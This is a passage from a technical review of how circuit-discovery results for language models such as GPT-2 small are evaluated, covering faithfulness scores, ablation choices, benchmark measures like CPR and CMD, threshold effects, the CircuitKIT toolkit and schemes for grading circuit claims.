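Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, which estimates each head's effect from gradients. All three methods used or approximated resample ablation, but the reference circuit was for zero ablation. An algorithm was therefore penalized for correctly leaving out the position edge. If each connection counts as one edge, the model needs three edges under resample ablation and four under zero ablation, so the correct three-edge circuit would have had a true positive rate of 75%.

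When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit for resample ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. They got the same result for a second Tracr model, which reverses a sequence. They had also changed subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to rank edges instead of nodes. A method that ranks nodes has to include every edge between two important nodes, even a useless one, so the new reference circuit may not explain all of the improvement in these two methods.

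Tests against the IOI circuit have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues evaluated their 26 heads with mean ablation, so an algorithm that uses resample ablation may select different heads even if it works correctly.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. It uses 14 reference circuits. Ten come from InterpBench and are known by construction. The other four come from earlier human analysis of IOI, greater-than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and of the docstring task in a four-layer model.

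The human-derived circuits may be wrong or incomplete. The docstring circuit matched its model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, while the constructed circuits matched theirs on at least 97%.

Geng and colleagues built rival circuits in two ways. In the first, they replaced anywhere from one part to 75% of the reference circuit with an equal number of parts from outside it. In the second, they ran each of EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-level version of subnetwork probing 30 times per task, and cut every result to the size of the reference circuit.

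They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. To decide which circuit was better, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. On greater-than, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a valid later year. Everything outside the circuit took its values from other prompts, with three different replacements for each test prompt. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the held-out prompts.

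Under resample ablation, misranking was common among the circuits that the algorithms found:

| Discovery method | Human-derived tasks: pairs misranked | Average loss (points) | InterpBench tasks: pairs misranked | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

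Each loss is the drop in held-out performance from choosing the worse circuit in a misranked pair. An uninformative score would misrank about half of untied pairs, so faithfulness is informative but often wrong.

The range of 13.2% to 24.4% is less alarming because the losses are small. On the human-derived tasks, one percentage point is about three answers out of 300, so chance could reverse the order of two nearly equal circuits. The two measures can also rank circuits differently, because a circuit can be closer to the model's probabilities overall and still change a few more answers that were nearly tied.

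Some misrankings led to much larger losses. Among the circuits made by replacing parts, faithfulness misranked 2,879 pairs on the human-derived tasks under resample ablation, and 333 of these misrankings lost at least five points. When Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness with zero ablation but kept resample ablation for the held-out test, it misranked 53.4% of the greater-than pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Given the X-Proportion result, it is unsurprising that circuits which do well under one ablation do badly under another.

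Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the replacement values, which change the inputs that the circuit's parts receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal values of some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

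This is good evidence that the replacement values affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause of misranking, because the search could try up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it reverses a ranking. The restored values may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute on its own, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

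The held-out test measures behaviour, even on InterpBench, where the researchers know the mechanism. On InterpBench's sequence-reversal task, the known circuit matched the full model on 97.8% of answers, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size averaged 100%. A researcher who chose by held-out performance would therefore reject the known circuit. So the misranking rates show how often two measures of behaviour disagree, not how often a researcher using faithfulness would reject the true mechanism.

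### From built models to GPT-2 small

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method which fails on their small models won't work on large ones. Success on such models is weaker evidence than failure, partly because each model performs only one task. Tests on them can't show, for example, whether a method confuses parts specific to IOI with parts that serve many tasks.

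GPT-2 small also seems to have more redundancy. Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another sentence, and measured how often the IOI answer was then wrong:

| Model | Median component in the circuit | Median component outside it |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench's IOI model | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The figures for GPT-2 small leave out the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues did not study. Replacing it made nearly every answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the real circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. They also point out that some components outside the circuit have larger effects than some inside it.

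But the 0.8% is probably not a real effect. The published formula counts every wrong answer, and GPT-2 small gets 0.7% to 0.9% of ordinary IOI sentences wrong without any intervention. The low figure for the circuit's own components fits the redundancy explanation, but it has other possible causes. GPT-2 small usually scores the right name far above the wrong one, so weakening one head rarely changes the answer. Also, each step of the circuit has its own layer in the built model, while several heads share each step in GPT-2 small.

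The backup name movers are stronger evidence of redundancy. InterpBench's training would penalise a head that did nothing until the name movers failed, because that head would be outside the simplified circuit. A measure can therefore do well on InterpBench and still miss the backups in GPT-2 small.

A method's failure on built models doesn't always carry over to other models either. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on InterpBench, and plain EAP was the worst at recovering the circuits. They found very small gradients in these models, possibly because they had trained each model until it followed its circuit perfectly. EAP relies on gradients, so its low score may partly reflect how the models were built. In Geng and colleagues' held-out tests, EAP's circuits averaged 26% on one InterpBench task, while EAP-IG's averaged 100%. On the four human-derived tasks, EAP was never more than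 eight points behind EAP-IG.

EAP-IG had the lowest misranking rate on InterpBench and the highest on the human-derived tasks, and the reverse was true of edge-level subnetwork probing. This is partly because nearly all of EAP-IG's circuits on InterpBench matched the full model on every held-out answer, so they tied with each other, and tied pairs can't count as misranked.

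## Comparing scores between circuits

A circuit that preserves 90% of the full model's logit difference on one task is not necessarily better than a circuit that preserves 87% on another. A model with everything ablated may still do part of one task and none of the other, so the two percentages can have different baselines. The circuits may also differ in size, one may be made up of heads and the other of edges, and the scores may come from different ablations. Because each score is a percentage of the full model's logit difference, a circuit can score far above 100% when that difference is small, as on the TripleIO prompts.

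### Correcting for the floor

A fairer scale would give 0 to the fully ablated model and 1 to the full model. Subtracting the ablated model's score from every score moves the floor to 0. Dividing by the distance between the ablated and the full model then moves the full model to 1:

corrected faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) ÷ (F(M) − F(∅))

As before, F is the mean logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the full model; ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares discovery methods on shared tasks.

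Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0, the ablated model's is 2.0 and the circuit's is 3.48. The raw score is 3.48 ÷ 4.0, or 87%. But the circuit has restored only 1.48 of the 2.0 that ablation removed, so its corrected score is 74%. The correction can reverse a ranking or raise a score:

| Raw score | Ablated model, as a share of the full model | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 50% | 74% |
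| 90% | 70% | 67% |
| 87% | −100% | 93.5% |

The floor depends on the replacement prompts. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues replace only the second mention of the repeated name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The model should then give "Mary" and "John" about the same probability, which puts the floor near 0. If the replacement prompt swaps the two names instead, the ablated model should favour "John" about as strongly as the full model favours "Mary", which puts the floor near −100%.

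Two circuits tested with the same task, prompts and ablation have the same floor, so correcting for it can't change their order. The correction affects the ranking only when the floors differ. The corrected score becomes unstable when the full model scores barely above the floor. For example, if the full model scores 2.1 and the ablated model scores 2.0, a circuit that scores 2.2 gets a corrected score of 200%.

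### Counting heads and edges on one scale

Comparing circuit sizes requires a common unit. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a fraction of a node's neurons as the same fraction of those edges. Dividing the circuit's edge count by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's share of the graph.

Heads differ greatly in size under this rule. In GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges, head 0.1 has 409 outgoing edges because it can influence every later layer, while head 11.2 has two. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit add up to 3,641 edges, or 11% of the graph. Including the MLPs and the input, which Wang and colleagues left intact, brings the total to 20%.

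The rule makes circuits of whole nodes look large, since keeping a head for one connection adds as much to the measured size as using all of its connections. Mueller and colleagues say this is probably why such circuits did poorly in their benchmark. When an edge-level circuit beats a node-level one, some of its advantage may therefore come from the unit used to measure size.

### Two measures from one curve

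Mueller and colleagues measure corrected faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, to avoid depending on a single cut-off. They plot corrected faithfulness against size and calculate two areas from the plot.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, where a circuit matches the full model, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues introduced both because some researchers had been using "faithfulness" to look for the parts that help the model do the task, while others had been using it to look for every part with a strong effect, including parts that work against the right answer.

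The two measures can disagree about which method is better. In this invented example, method B's circuits overshoot the full model:

| Share of edges kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | 0.81 | 1.24 |
| **CMD** | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Each area is the sum of three strips, each with an area equal to its width times the average height of its two ends. For method B's CPR, that is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.24. For its CMD, the distances from 1 are 1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.44. Method B has the better score for performance (CPR) but the worse score for closeness to the model (CMD).

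For a researcher who wants to explain GPT-2 small, CMD matters more than CPR. Leaving out the negative name movers tends to raise CPR, even though those heads are part of how the model behaves.

### The benchmark's results for GPT-2 small

IOI is the only one of the benchmark's tasks that GPT-2 small can do. The table combines results from Mueller and colleagues with later ones from a competition at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The competition used a private test set with names and objects that did not appear in the public data.

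| Method | Test set | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | Public | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | Public | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP with mean ablation | Public | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| EAP with counterfactual prompts | Public | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Public | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| EAP-IG | Public | 0.03 | 2.01 |
| Patching every edge separately | Public | 0.02 | 2.28 |
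| EAP-IG | Private | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Improved edge selection | Private | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Scoring whole paths | Private | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| Hybrid ensemble | Private | 0.03 | 2.43 |

Mueller and colleagues build two series of circuits from each method's edge scores. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest scores, which should help the task most. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. A method can therefore do well on both measures without any one circuit doing well on both. EAP-IG's CPR of 2.01 and CMD of 0.03, for example, must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.01 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 1.01.

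Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep by matching the full model's output. Its CPR of 0.96 is close to the score a perfect imitation of the model would get, but it ranks far below the methods that overshoot that score.

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR, 2.43. Averaged over sizes, its circuits had more than twice the full model's preference for the right name, measured from the floor. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP with those from Edge Pruning, which they initialised with EAP-IG's scores. They chose the settings for Edge Pruning by minimising CMD minus CPR, so the tuning favoured circuits that overshoot the full model.

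Differences in CMD among the best methods are too small to interpret. Arad and colleagues report 0.03 for the EAP-IG baseline on the private set, while Mondorf and colleagues report 0.02, and every competition entry scored one of these two values. The two papers also report different CPRs for the baseline, 1.85 and 1.89. The hybrid ensemble's lead in CPR is much larger than that difference, but the improved edge selection's lead is not. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner, because the best one depends on the measure.

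CMD also depends little on circuits of the size that researchers usually publish. CPR and CMD are both areas computed over the share of edges on a linear scale, so half of the range covers circuits with more than 50% of the model's edges. If random circuits scored 0 at every size up to 50%, a straight line from that point to the full model would give a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which match the values reported for the random baseline. A method whose circuits scored 0 at every size up to 1% of the edges (about 325 edges) and matched the model perfectly at every larger size tested would have a CMD of 0.01, better than any method in the table, even though its small circuits would be useless.

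Scores also depend on how closely the search for a circuit resembles the test. The benchmark always tests circuits with counterfactual prompts. EAP's CMD was 0.03 when it also searched with counterfactual prompts and 0.28 when it searched with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because searching with counterfactual prompts resembles the test more closely, so the gap doesn't show that mean ablation finds worse circuits in general.

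Methods that do well on GPT-2 small do not reliably do well on other models either. Patching every edge separately had the lowest CMD in the original results, but its CMD for IOI in Qwen-2.5, a model about four times as large, was 0.49. The CMD for scoring whole paths rose from 0.02 in GPT-2 small to 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran the exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that measuring each edge alone may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

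### A ranking that changes with the threshold

Researchers can also fix a level of faithfulness and compare the sizes of the circuits that reach it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) does this for two versions of GPT-2 small, both trained further from the original model on the same billion tokens. The standard version trained normally, while the adversarial version also learned to predict text when small changes to the token representations made the task as hard as possible. Both still chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts.

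Elimadi ranked the edges of each model with EAP-IG and measured faithfulness on 200 prompts at 16 circuit sizes, including these:

| Edges kept | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a threshold of 70%, the standard model's circuit has 512 edges and the adversarially trained model's has 1,000. At 80% and 85%, both have 1,000. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. A reader shown only one threshold would conclude that adversarial training makes the IOI circuit larger if it were 70%, or eight times smaller if it were 95%.

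Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% faithfulness as a circuit. Applying that cutoff would remove the reversal and leave a tie followed by a lead for the adversarial model. But 85% is a convention, and a researcher could defend 80% or 90% equally well. The lead at high thresholds recurred in every adversarially trained version, across different training strengths and with a second body of text, but the evidence comes from only one task and one discovery method.

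The whole curve also shows how easily small changes in score can alter the circuit size measured at a single threshold. The standard model reaches 89% with 2,000 edges, one point short of the 90% threshold, so its circuit is counted as twice that size. The adversarial model passes 95% at 2,000 edges but falls back to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the adversarial model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

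Condensing the curve into one area brings back part of the problem. Elimadi calculates the area on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of circuit size has the same weight, and gets 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarial one. On the linear scale that Mueller and colleagues use, the same measurements give areas of about 0.94 and 0.96, which puts the adversarial model ahead. The ranking changes because circuits below 1,000 edges, where the standard model does better, get most of the weight on the logarithmic scale and almost none on the linear one.

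The floor may also be a problem in this study. Elimadi's formula subtracts the score of the fully corrupted model, so a circuit too small to carry any information should score 0. But both IOI curves start at about −0.97 and stay there for circuits of up to four edges. Elimadi suggests that ranking edges by the size of their effect includes harmful ones. Another possibility is that the floor was never subtracted. The corrupted prompts swap the two names, so an uncorrected score would start near −1. If the floor wasn't subtracted, a reported 85% would be about 92% after correction. The order of the two models would hardly change, because their curves start almost level, but the thresholds would not mean the same as in other studies. On greater-than, both curves start at 0, and Elimadi warns that the areas under the curves for the two tasks are not directly comparable.

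### CircuitKIT

Many of these differences arise because each research group publishes its own code with its own ablation built in. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which aims to replace this with a shared procedure. The group released CircuitKIT in July 2026 through the company Lexsi Labs, under a source-available licence.

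The toolkit's 13 discovery algorithms all produce the same kind of record, which contains the task, the model, the algorithm and its settings, the level of detail and a score for every component. A single command runs six diagnostics on that record, so a researcher can test an ACDC circuit and an EAP-IG circuit with identical code. Seth and colleagues use several checks instead of one faithfulness score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

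Six of the algorithms have been tested on four families of models. The other seven have so far been validated only on GPT-2 and IOI, so IOI is a poor source of independent evidence about them. The record also describes circuits at the level of nodes or neurons, so it is better suited to comparing important heads than to supporting claims about particular edges.

The toolkit can turn a user's dataset into a discovery task by generating the corrupted half of each pair of prompts. This lets researchers study circuits beyond the usual tasks, but if two users applied different templates to the same data, their scores would measure different things.

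### What has to stay the same

The requirements grow as the circuits being compared have less in common:

| Comparison | What to hold fixed | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery methods on one task | Model, prompts, corrupted prompts, ablation, measure, unit of size, range of sizes, data for the search | Repeated searches on resampled prompts |
| Circuits for one task | Model, test prompts, ablation, token positions, measure, unit of size | Equal sizes, equal faithfulness or a full curve |
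| Circuits for different tasks | Model, type of ablation, type of measure, unit of size | Floor correction, similar success rates, random circuits of the same size for each task |

Mueller and colleagues say that their measures, CPR and CMD, compare methods and not individual circuits. The benchmark doesn't account for computing time, and Arad and colleagues identify this as a gap. A slightly higher score may not justify using a method that needs a thousand times as much computation.

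One circuit is clearly better than another on the same task only if it is at least as good in both size and faithfulness. A 300-edge circuit with 90% faithfulness is better than a 500-edge circuit with 85%. But if the smaller circuit has 85% and the larger one 90%, ranking them requires deciding whether the extra faithfulness justifies 200 more edges. When the circuits come from two models, as in Elimadi's study, the models also need to be about equally good at the task. Elimadi excluded the greater-than task from the main comparison because the adversarial model's probability score was 0.44 and the standard model's was 0.67.

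Comparing circuits for different tasks also assumes that a percentage point means the same thing on each. Floor correction gives the scales the same endpoints but doesn't make the distances between them equivalent. On greater-than, the usual score is a difference between probabilities and can't exceed 1, so if the full model scores 0.67, a circuit can reach at most 149% of that score before correction. The logit difference for IOI has no such limit. Using logit differences for both tasks would remove this mismatch, but greater-than has many right answers, so researchers would have to decide how to combine their logits.

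The ablations need to remove comparable information too. For greater-than, the counterparts of IOI's three-name sentences are sentences whose starting year ends in 01. These remove the original lower limit but keep the signal to predict a year. Researchers can argue that the two ablations match, but no score tests this.

With those assumptions, it is reasonable to make a claim such as "both circuits recover at least 80% of what ablation removes, and random circuits of the same size recover almost nothing", but not to claim that researchers understand one task better because its circuit scores three points higher. The benchmark can't settle such questions for GPT-2 small, because Arad and colleagues include a model on a task only if its accuracy is at least 75%, and GPT-2 small's accuracy on the other tasks is below 10%.

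## Schemes for grading circuit claims

Faithfulness scores are hard to compare across tasks, so several researchers have proposed grading circuit claims instead. A grade would summarise how well the evidence as a whole supports a claim, whatever the task or measure.

### One number, ordered levels or a profile

A grading scheme can report a single number, one of a few ordered levels, or a profile that lists separate results side by side.

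Grading with a single number ranks all claims and can reflect small changes in the evidence. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, suggest calculating the number with probabilistic logic, in which weighted rules link a claim to the observations and assumptions behind it. People would then check the values. But a single number requires deciding how much each kind of evidence counts relative to the others, and it can hide differences between claims. Suppose circuit A scores 0.9 on causal tests with the original prompts and 0.1 on tests with new prompts, while circuit B scores 0.5 on both. Both average 0.5, although A needs testing on more prompts and B needs better evidence of every kind.

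Ordered levels specify the evidence required for each grade, rather than how much of one kind of evidence can make up for a lack of another. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a page on a website about circuit claims, argues that a score such as 0.73 implies more precision than the evidence has. It also argues that going from one causal experiment to five agreeing lines of evidence changes what a claim means, which a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would hide. The drawback of levels is that a claim that meets all but one of the conditions for the next level gets the same grade as a claim that meets none of them.

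A profile distinguishes circuits A and B and shows what to test next. Barez and colleagues propose one with five dimensions: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They acknowledge that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration against data, and that measuring human interpretability requires slow, expensive and subjective studies. A profile also leaves most pairs of circuits unranked. If two circuits were equally likely to score higher on each of five independent dimensions, one of them would score higher on all five only about 6% of the time.

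### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity combines a profile with ordered levels. Its taxonomy page is dated 16 May 2026. The site's main pages list no author or institution, so its grades are the judgements of unidentified assessors. There is no sign of a matching paper or outside review.

The framework sorts 27 criteria into five kinds of validity. It adapts four kinds from research methods in other sciences and adds a fifth, interpretive validity, for circuit research.

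| Kind of validity | Question | What it could mean for IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the claim name a coherent thing? | Do the 26 heads serve IOI in particular, or grammar in general? |
| Internal | Do these parts cause the behaviour? | What happens when researchers ablate the heads, or keep only them? |
| External | Does the result hold elsewhere? | Does the circuit work on other sentences, or exist in larger models? |
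| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | How wide is the confidence interval around 87%? |
| Interpretive | Does the description fit the evidence? | Do the tests support "name mover", and do they exclude other accounts? |

The results then determine a level. *Verdicts* lists five, and each requires everything below it:

| Level | Main additional evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
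| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the circuit does more harm than ablating a random set of the same size, and the effect is large enough to matter |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The circuit is sufficient and affects its own task much more than others; the result recurs across prompts, ablations or seeds; the main score has a confidence interval and a published reference point |
| 4. Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions agree, and the circuit holds up on new kinds of prompt or in another model size |
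| 5. Validated (within scope) | Every part has a known function, a new quantitative prediction has come true, and tests have located the limits of the claim |

A claim reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. The weakest of the five kinds of validity also caps the grade, so excellent causal experiments can't make up for an unreliable measure. This rule makes it harder to raise a grade by repeating the easiest test, but it also makes the grade sensitive to a single mistaken or missing assessment.

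The order of the levels reflects an assumption that a correctly identified circuit will be necessary, since a claim can't leave the first level, Proposed, without evidence of necessity. A correct claim about one of two redundant pathways would therefore remain Proposed, however well the pathway worked in isolation. Korznikov and colleagues' three neurons for "mirror" come close to this case.

Two other verdicts fall outside the five levels. A claim is disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it, and underdetermined if the evidence is about equally likely under two or more competing accounts (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The underdetermined verdict most directly reflects whether a result separates a claim from its rivals, while the numbered levels mostly record how many kinds of test the claim has passed.

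### How consistent the framework's grades are

The site's pages often grade the same circuit differently. *Verdicts* and *Verdict Tier 3* both list the greater-than circuit as an example of a Mechanistically supported claim, but its case study and the index of case studies grade it one level lower, as Causally suggestive. The index also puts copy suppression at level 2, while *Verdicts* puts it at level 3. *Verdicts* uses the docstring circuit as its example of an Underdetermined claim, but the circuit's case study grades it Causally suggestive.

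The order of the levels also varies. *Verdicts* ranks Triangulated above Mechanistically supported, while *The Five Validity Types* ranks it below and allows a Triangulated claim to lack a full check of its measurements. The index grades induction heads as Triangulated, so a reader could place them at either the third or the fourth level, depending on which page they follow.

*The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper in the field has reached Validated. Yet the index lists two claims at that level, and the modular addition case study assigns it to a one-layer model that learned to add numbers modulo 113. The contradiction remains even if those claims apply only to toy models, because *Verdicts* defines the top level as validation within a stated scope.

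The pages also differ in smaller ways. *Reading This Site* lists four kinds of validity to check instead of five. The taxonomy has seven labels for the level at which a claim describes a model, while *How to Audit a Claim* has five, with mostly different names. The authors may have revised only some of the pages.

The case study of the IOI circuit contains a more serious error. It first correctly gives 87% as the share of the logit difference that the 26 heads preserve when everything else is ablated. Later, a table of effects on different tasks and a discussion of how the effect grows with the strength of the intervention both give 87% as the drop caused by ablating the circuit. A drop that large would leave a logit difference of about 0.46. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't imply this, because a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary.

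The case study also states that ablating head 9.9 alone lowers the logit difference by about 1.2. Wang and colleagues found that ablating all three name movers together lowered it by only 5%, or about 0.18. Both errors concern necessity, which a claim must show to reach level 2. Correcting them might not change the grade, since Shi and colleagues found that ablating the IOI circuit does more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size, but the case study does not cite that result.

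The case study's overall verdict on the IOI claim is "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported", although *Verdicts* does not allow positions between levels. The weakest-dimension rule is also hard to apply. According to the case study, nobody has reported a confidence interval for the 87% figure, and *Verdicts* keeps a claim at Proposed (level 1) if its measurement is unreliable. If a missing interval counts as unreliable measurement, the IOI claim drops to that level.

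*Verdict Tier 3* adds to the confusion with a sample verdict that places an IOI claim at level 3. The sample attributes 87% recovery to three name movers instead of all 26 heads, and it gives their selectivity for IOI as 14.2, although the case study lists selectivity as untested. The sample may only illustrate the format, but *Verdict Tier 3* doesn't label the numbers as invented.

Some of the disagreement over greater-than comes from how the site describes the research. The case study counts sufficiency as only partly established because keeping only the circuit was not the main method, but Miller and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies lists that kind of test for greater-than. The case study also attributes the task to a few attention heads, whereas Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the circuit as relying heavily on MLPs. An assessor who corrected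 these points might choose a different grade without any new experiment.

The criteria are still useful as a list of questions to ask about a circuit, but the grades are much less useful because the site includes no data on whether two independent assessors would give the same grade.

### Pearl's ladder and the wording of claims

A claim can also be stronger than the kind of experiment behind it. In their paper of February 2026, Joshi and colleagues measure this with a ladder of three kinds of causal question, devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

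| Rung | Question about head 9.9 |
|---|---|
| Association | Does its activity predict that the model will answer "Mary"? |
| Intervention | Does ablating it change the average logit difference? |
| Counterfactual | On this particular sentence, would the model have answered "John" if the head's output had been different? |

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two rungs, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts. The difference is the gap:

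gap = claim rung − method rung (or 0 if the method rung is higher)

For example, activation patching is on the intervention rung. A paper that uses it to claim to have found "the circuit" for a task gets a gap of one, because "the" can imply that no other circuit would suffice.

Language models did most of the coding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read the full papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, following a written codebook with worked examples. People defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning for the examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers; 84% of those claims needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded all 186 claims using the same instructions.

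Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had set a target of more than 0.6 before seeing the data:

| What the models coded | Alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Method rung | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Claim rung | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Gap | 0.56 | 41.4% |

The models' codes therefore agreed fairly well on what a method can show, but fell short of the target for agreement on what a sentence asserts. Even good agreement wouldn't prove the codes right, because the models were trained on overlapping text and may share biases, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

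In the main coding, 53.5% of claims had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Most were one rung too strong, and 12.4% were two rungs too strong. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate, 64% across 16 papers. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the cause, since the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere.

The overall share of claims with gaps depends heavily on the coder. It was 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 and 65.6% with Mistral Large, a wider range than the confidence interval, which accounts only for the choice of papers. With Opus 4.5 itself working from the fixed instructions, it was 41.9%. Excluding gaps that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowers the rate in the main coding to 47.0%.

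The coding rules also raise the gap rate. They place a hedged claim such as "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes", because the study measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, not what its authors meant. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

The study's checklist for authors conflicts with its codebook. The codebook classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Researchers who read a concept from a model's activations without intervening on them could call the concept "encoded" and pass the checklist, but the study's coders would have given the same sentence a gap of two.

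The ladder does little to distinguish between published circuits, because about 80% of the claims in the sample rested on interventions, as does nearly all the evidence for circuits in GPT-2 small. The highest rung is also easier to reach for neural networks than for people. A doctor can't treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment, but a researcher can run the same sentence through GPT-2 small with and without an ablation. This answers a counterfactual question about one sentence and one ablation, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only one, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a separate requirement.

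### An audit of undisclosed assumptions

Drawing a causal claim from an experimental result requires assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state these assumptions. For the IOI circuit, they list three: the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task, patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest.

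Lin and Liu's May 2026 paper follows econometrics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can challenge them. They summarise their argument as "Validation is not identification." A faithfulness score describes the result of an experiment, and it supports a claim about the model's mechanism only if the assumptions hold.

One coder read ten papers in full. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover different methods, so the results don't estimate how common a practice is across the field.

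| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section that states its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it test whether an assumption is false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of such assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers in the last cell were both mainly critiques of existing methods.

Two people then coded 30 papers independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56 on the type of claim, 0.52 on tests of assumptions, 0.43 on the use of validation scores and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

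Lin and Liu treat the absence of a dedicated section on assumptions in all 30 papers as their most robust finding. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract can't contain such a section, so the coders would have found none even if every paper had one. The evidence on this point therefore comes from the full-text audit, which covers ten papers.

Lin and Liu are also too harsh on the IOI study. They describe it as patching 10 heads, although the circuit has 26. Wang and colleagues did not collect their assumptions in one place, but they tested one of the most important by using their completeness test to look for parallel pathways, and they reported that the circuit failed the test's hardest version. Lin and Liu nonetheless state that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem.

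To improve disclosure, Lin and Liu propose that papers do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result changes without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

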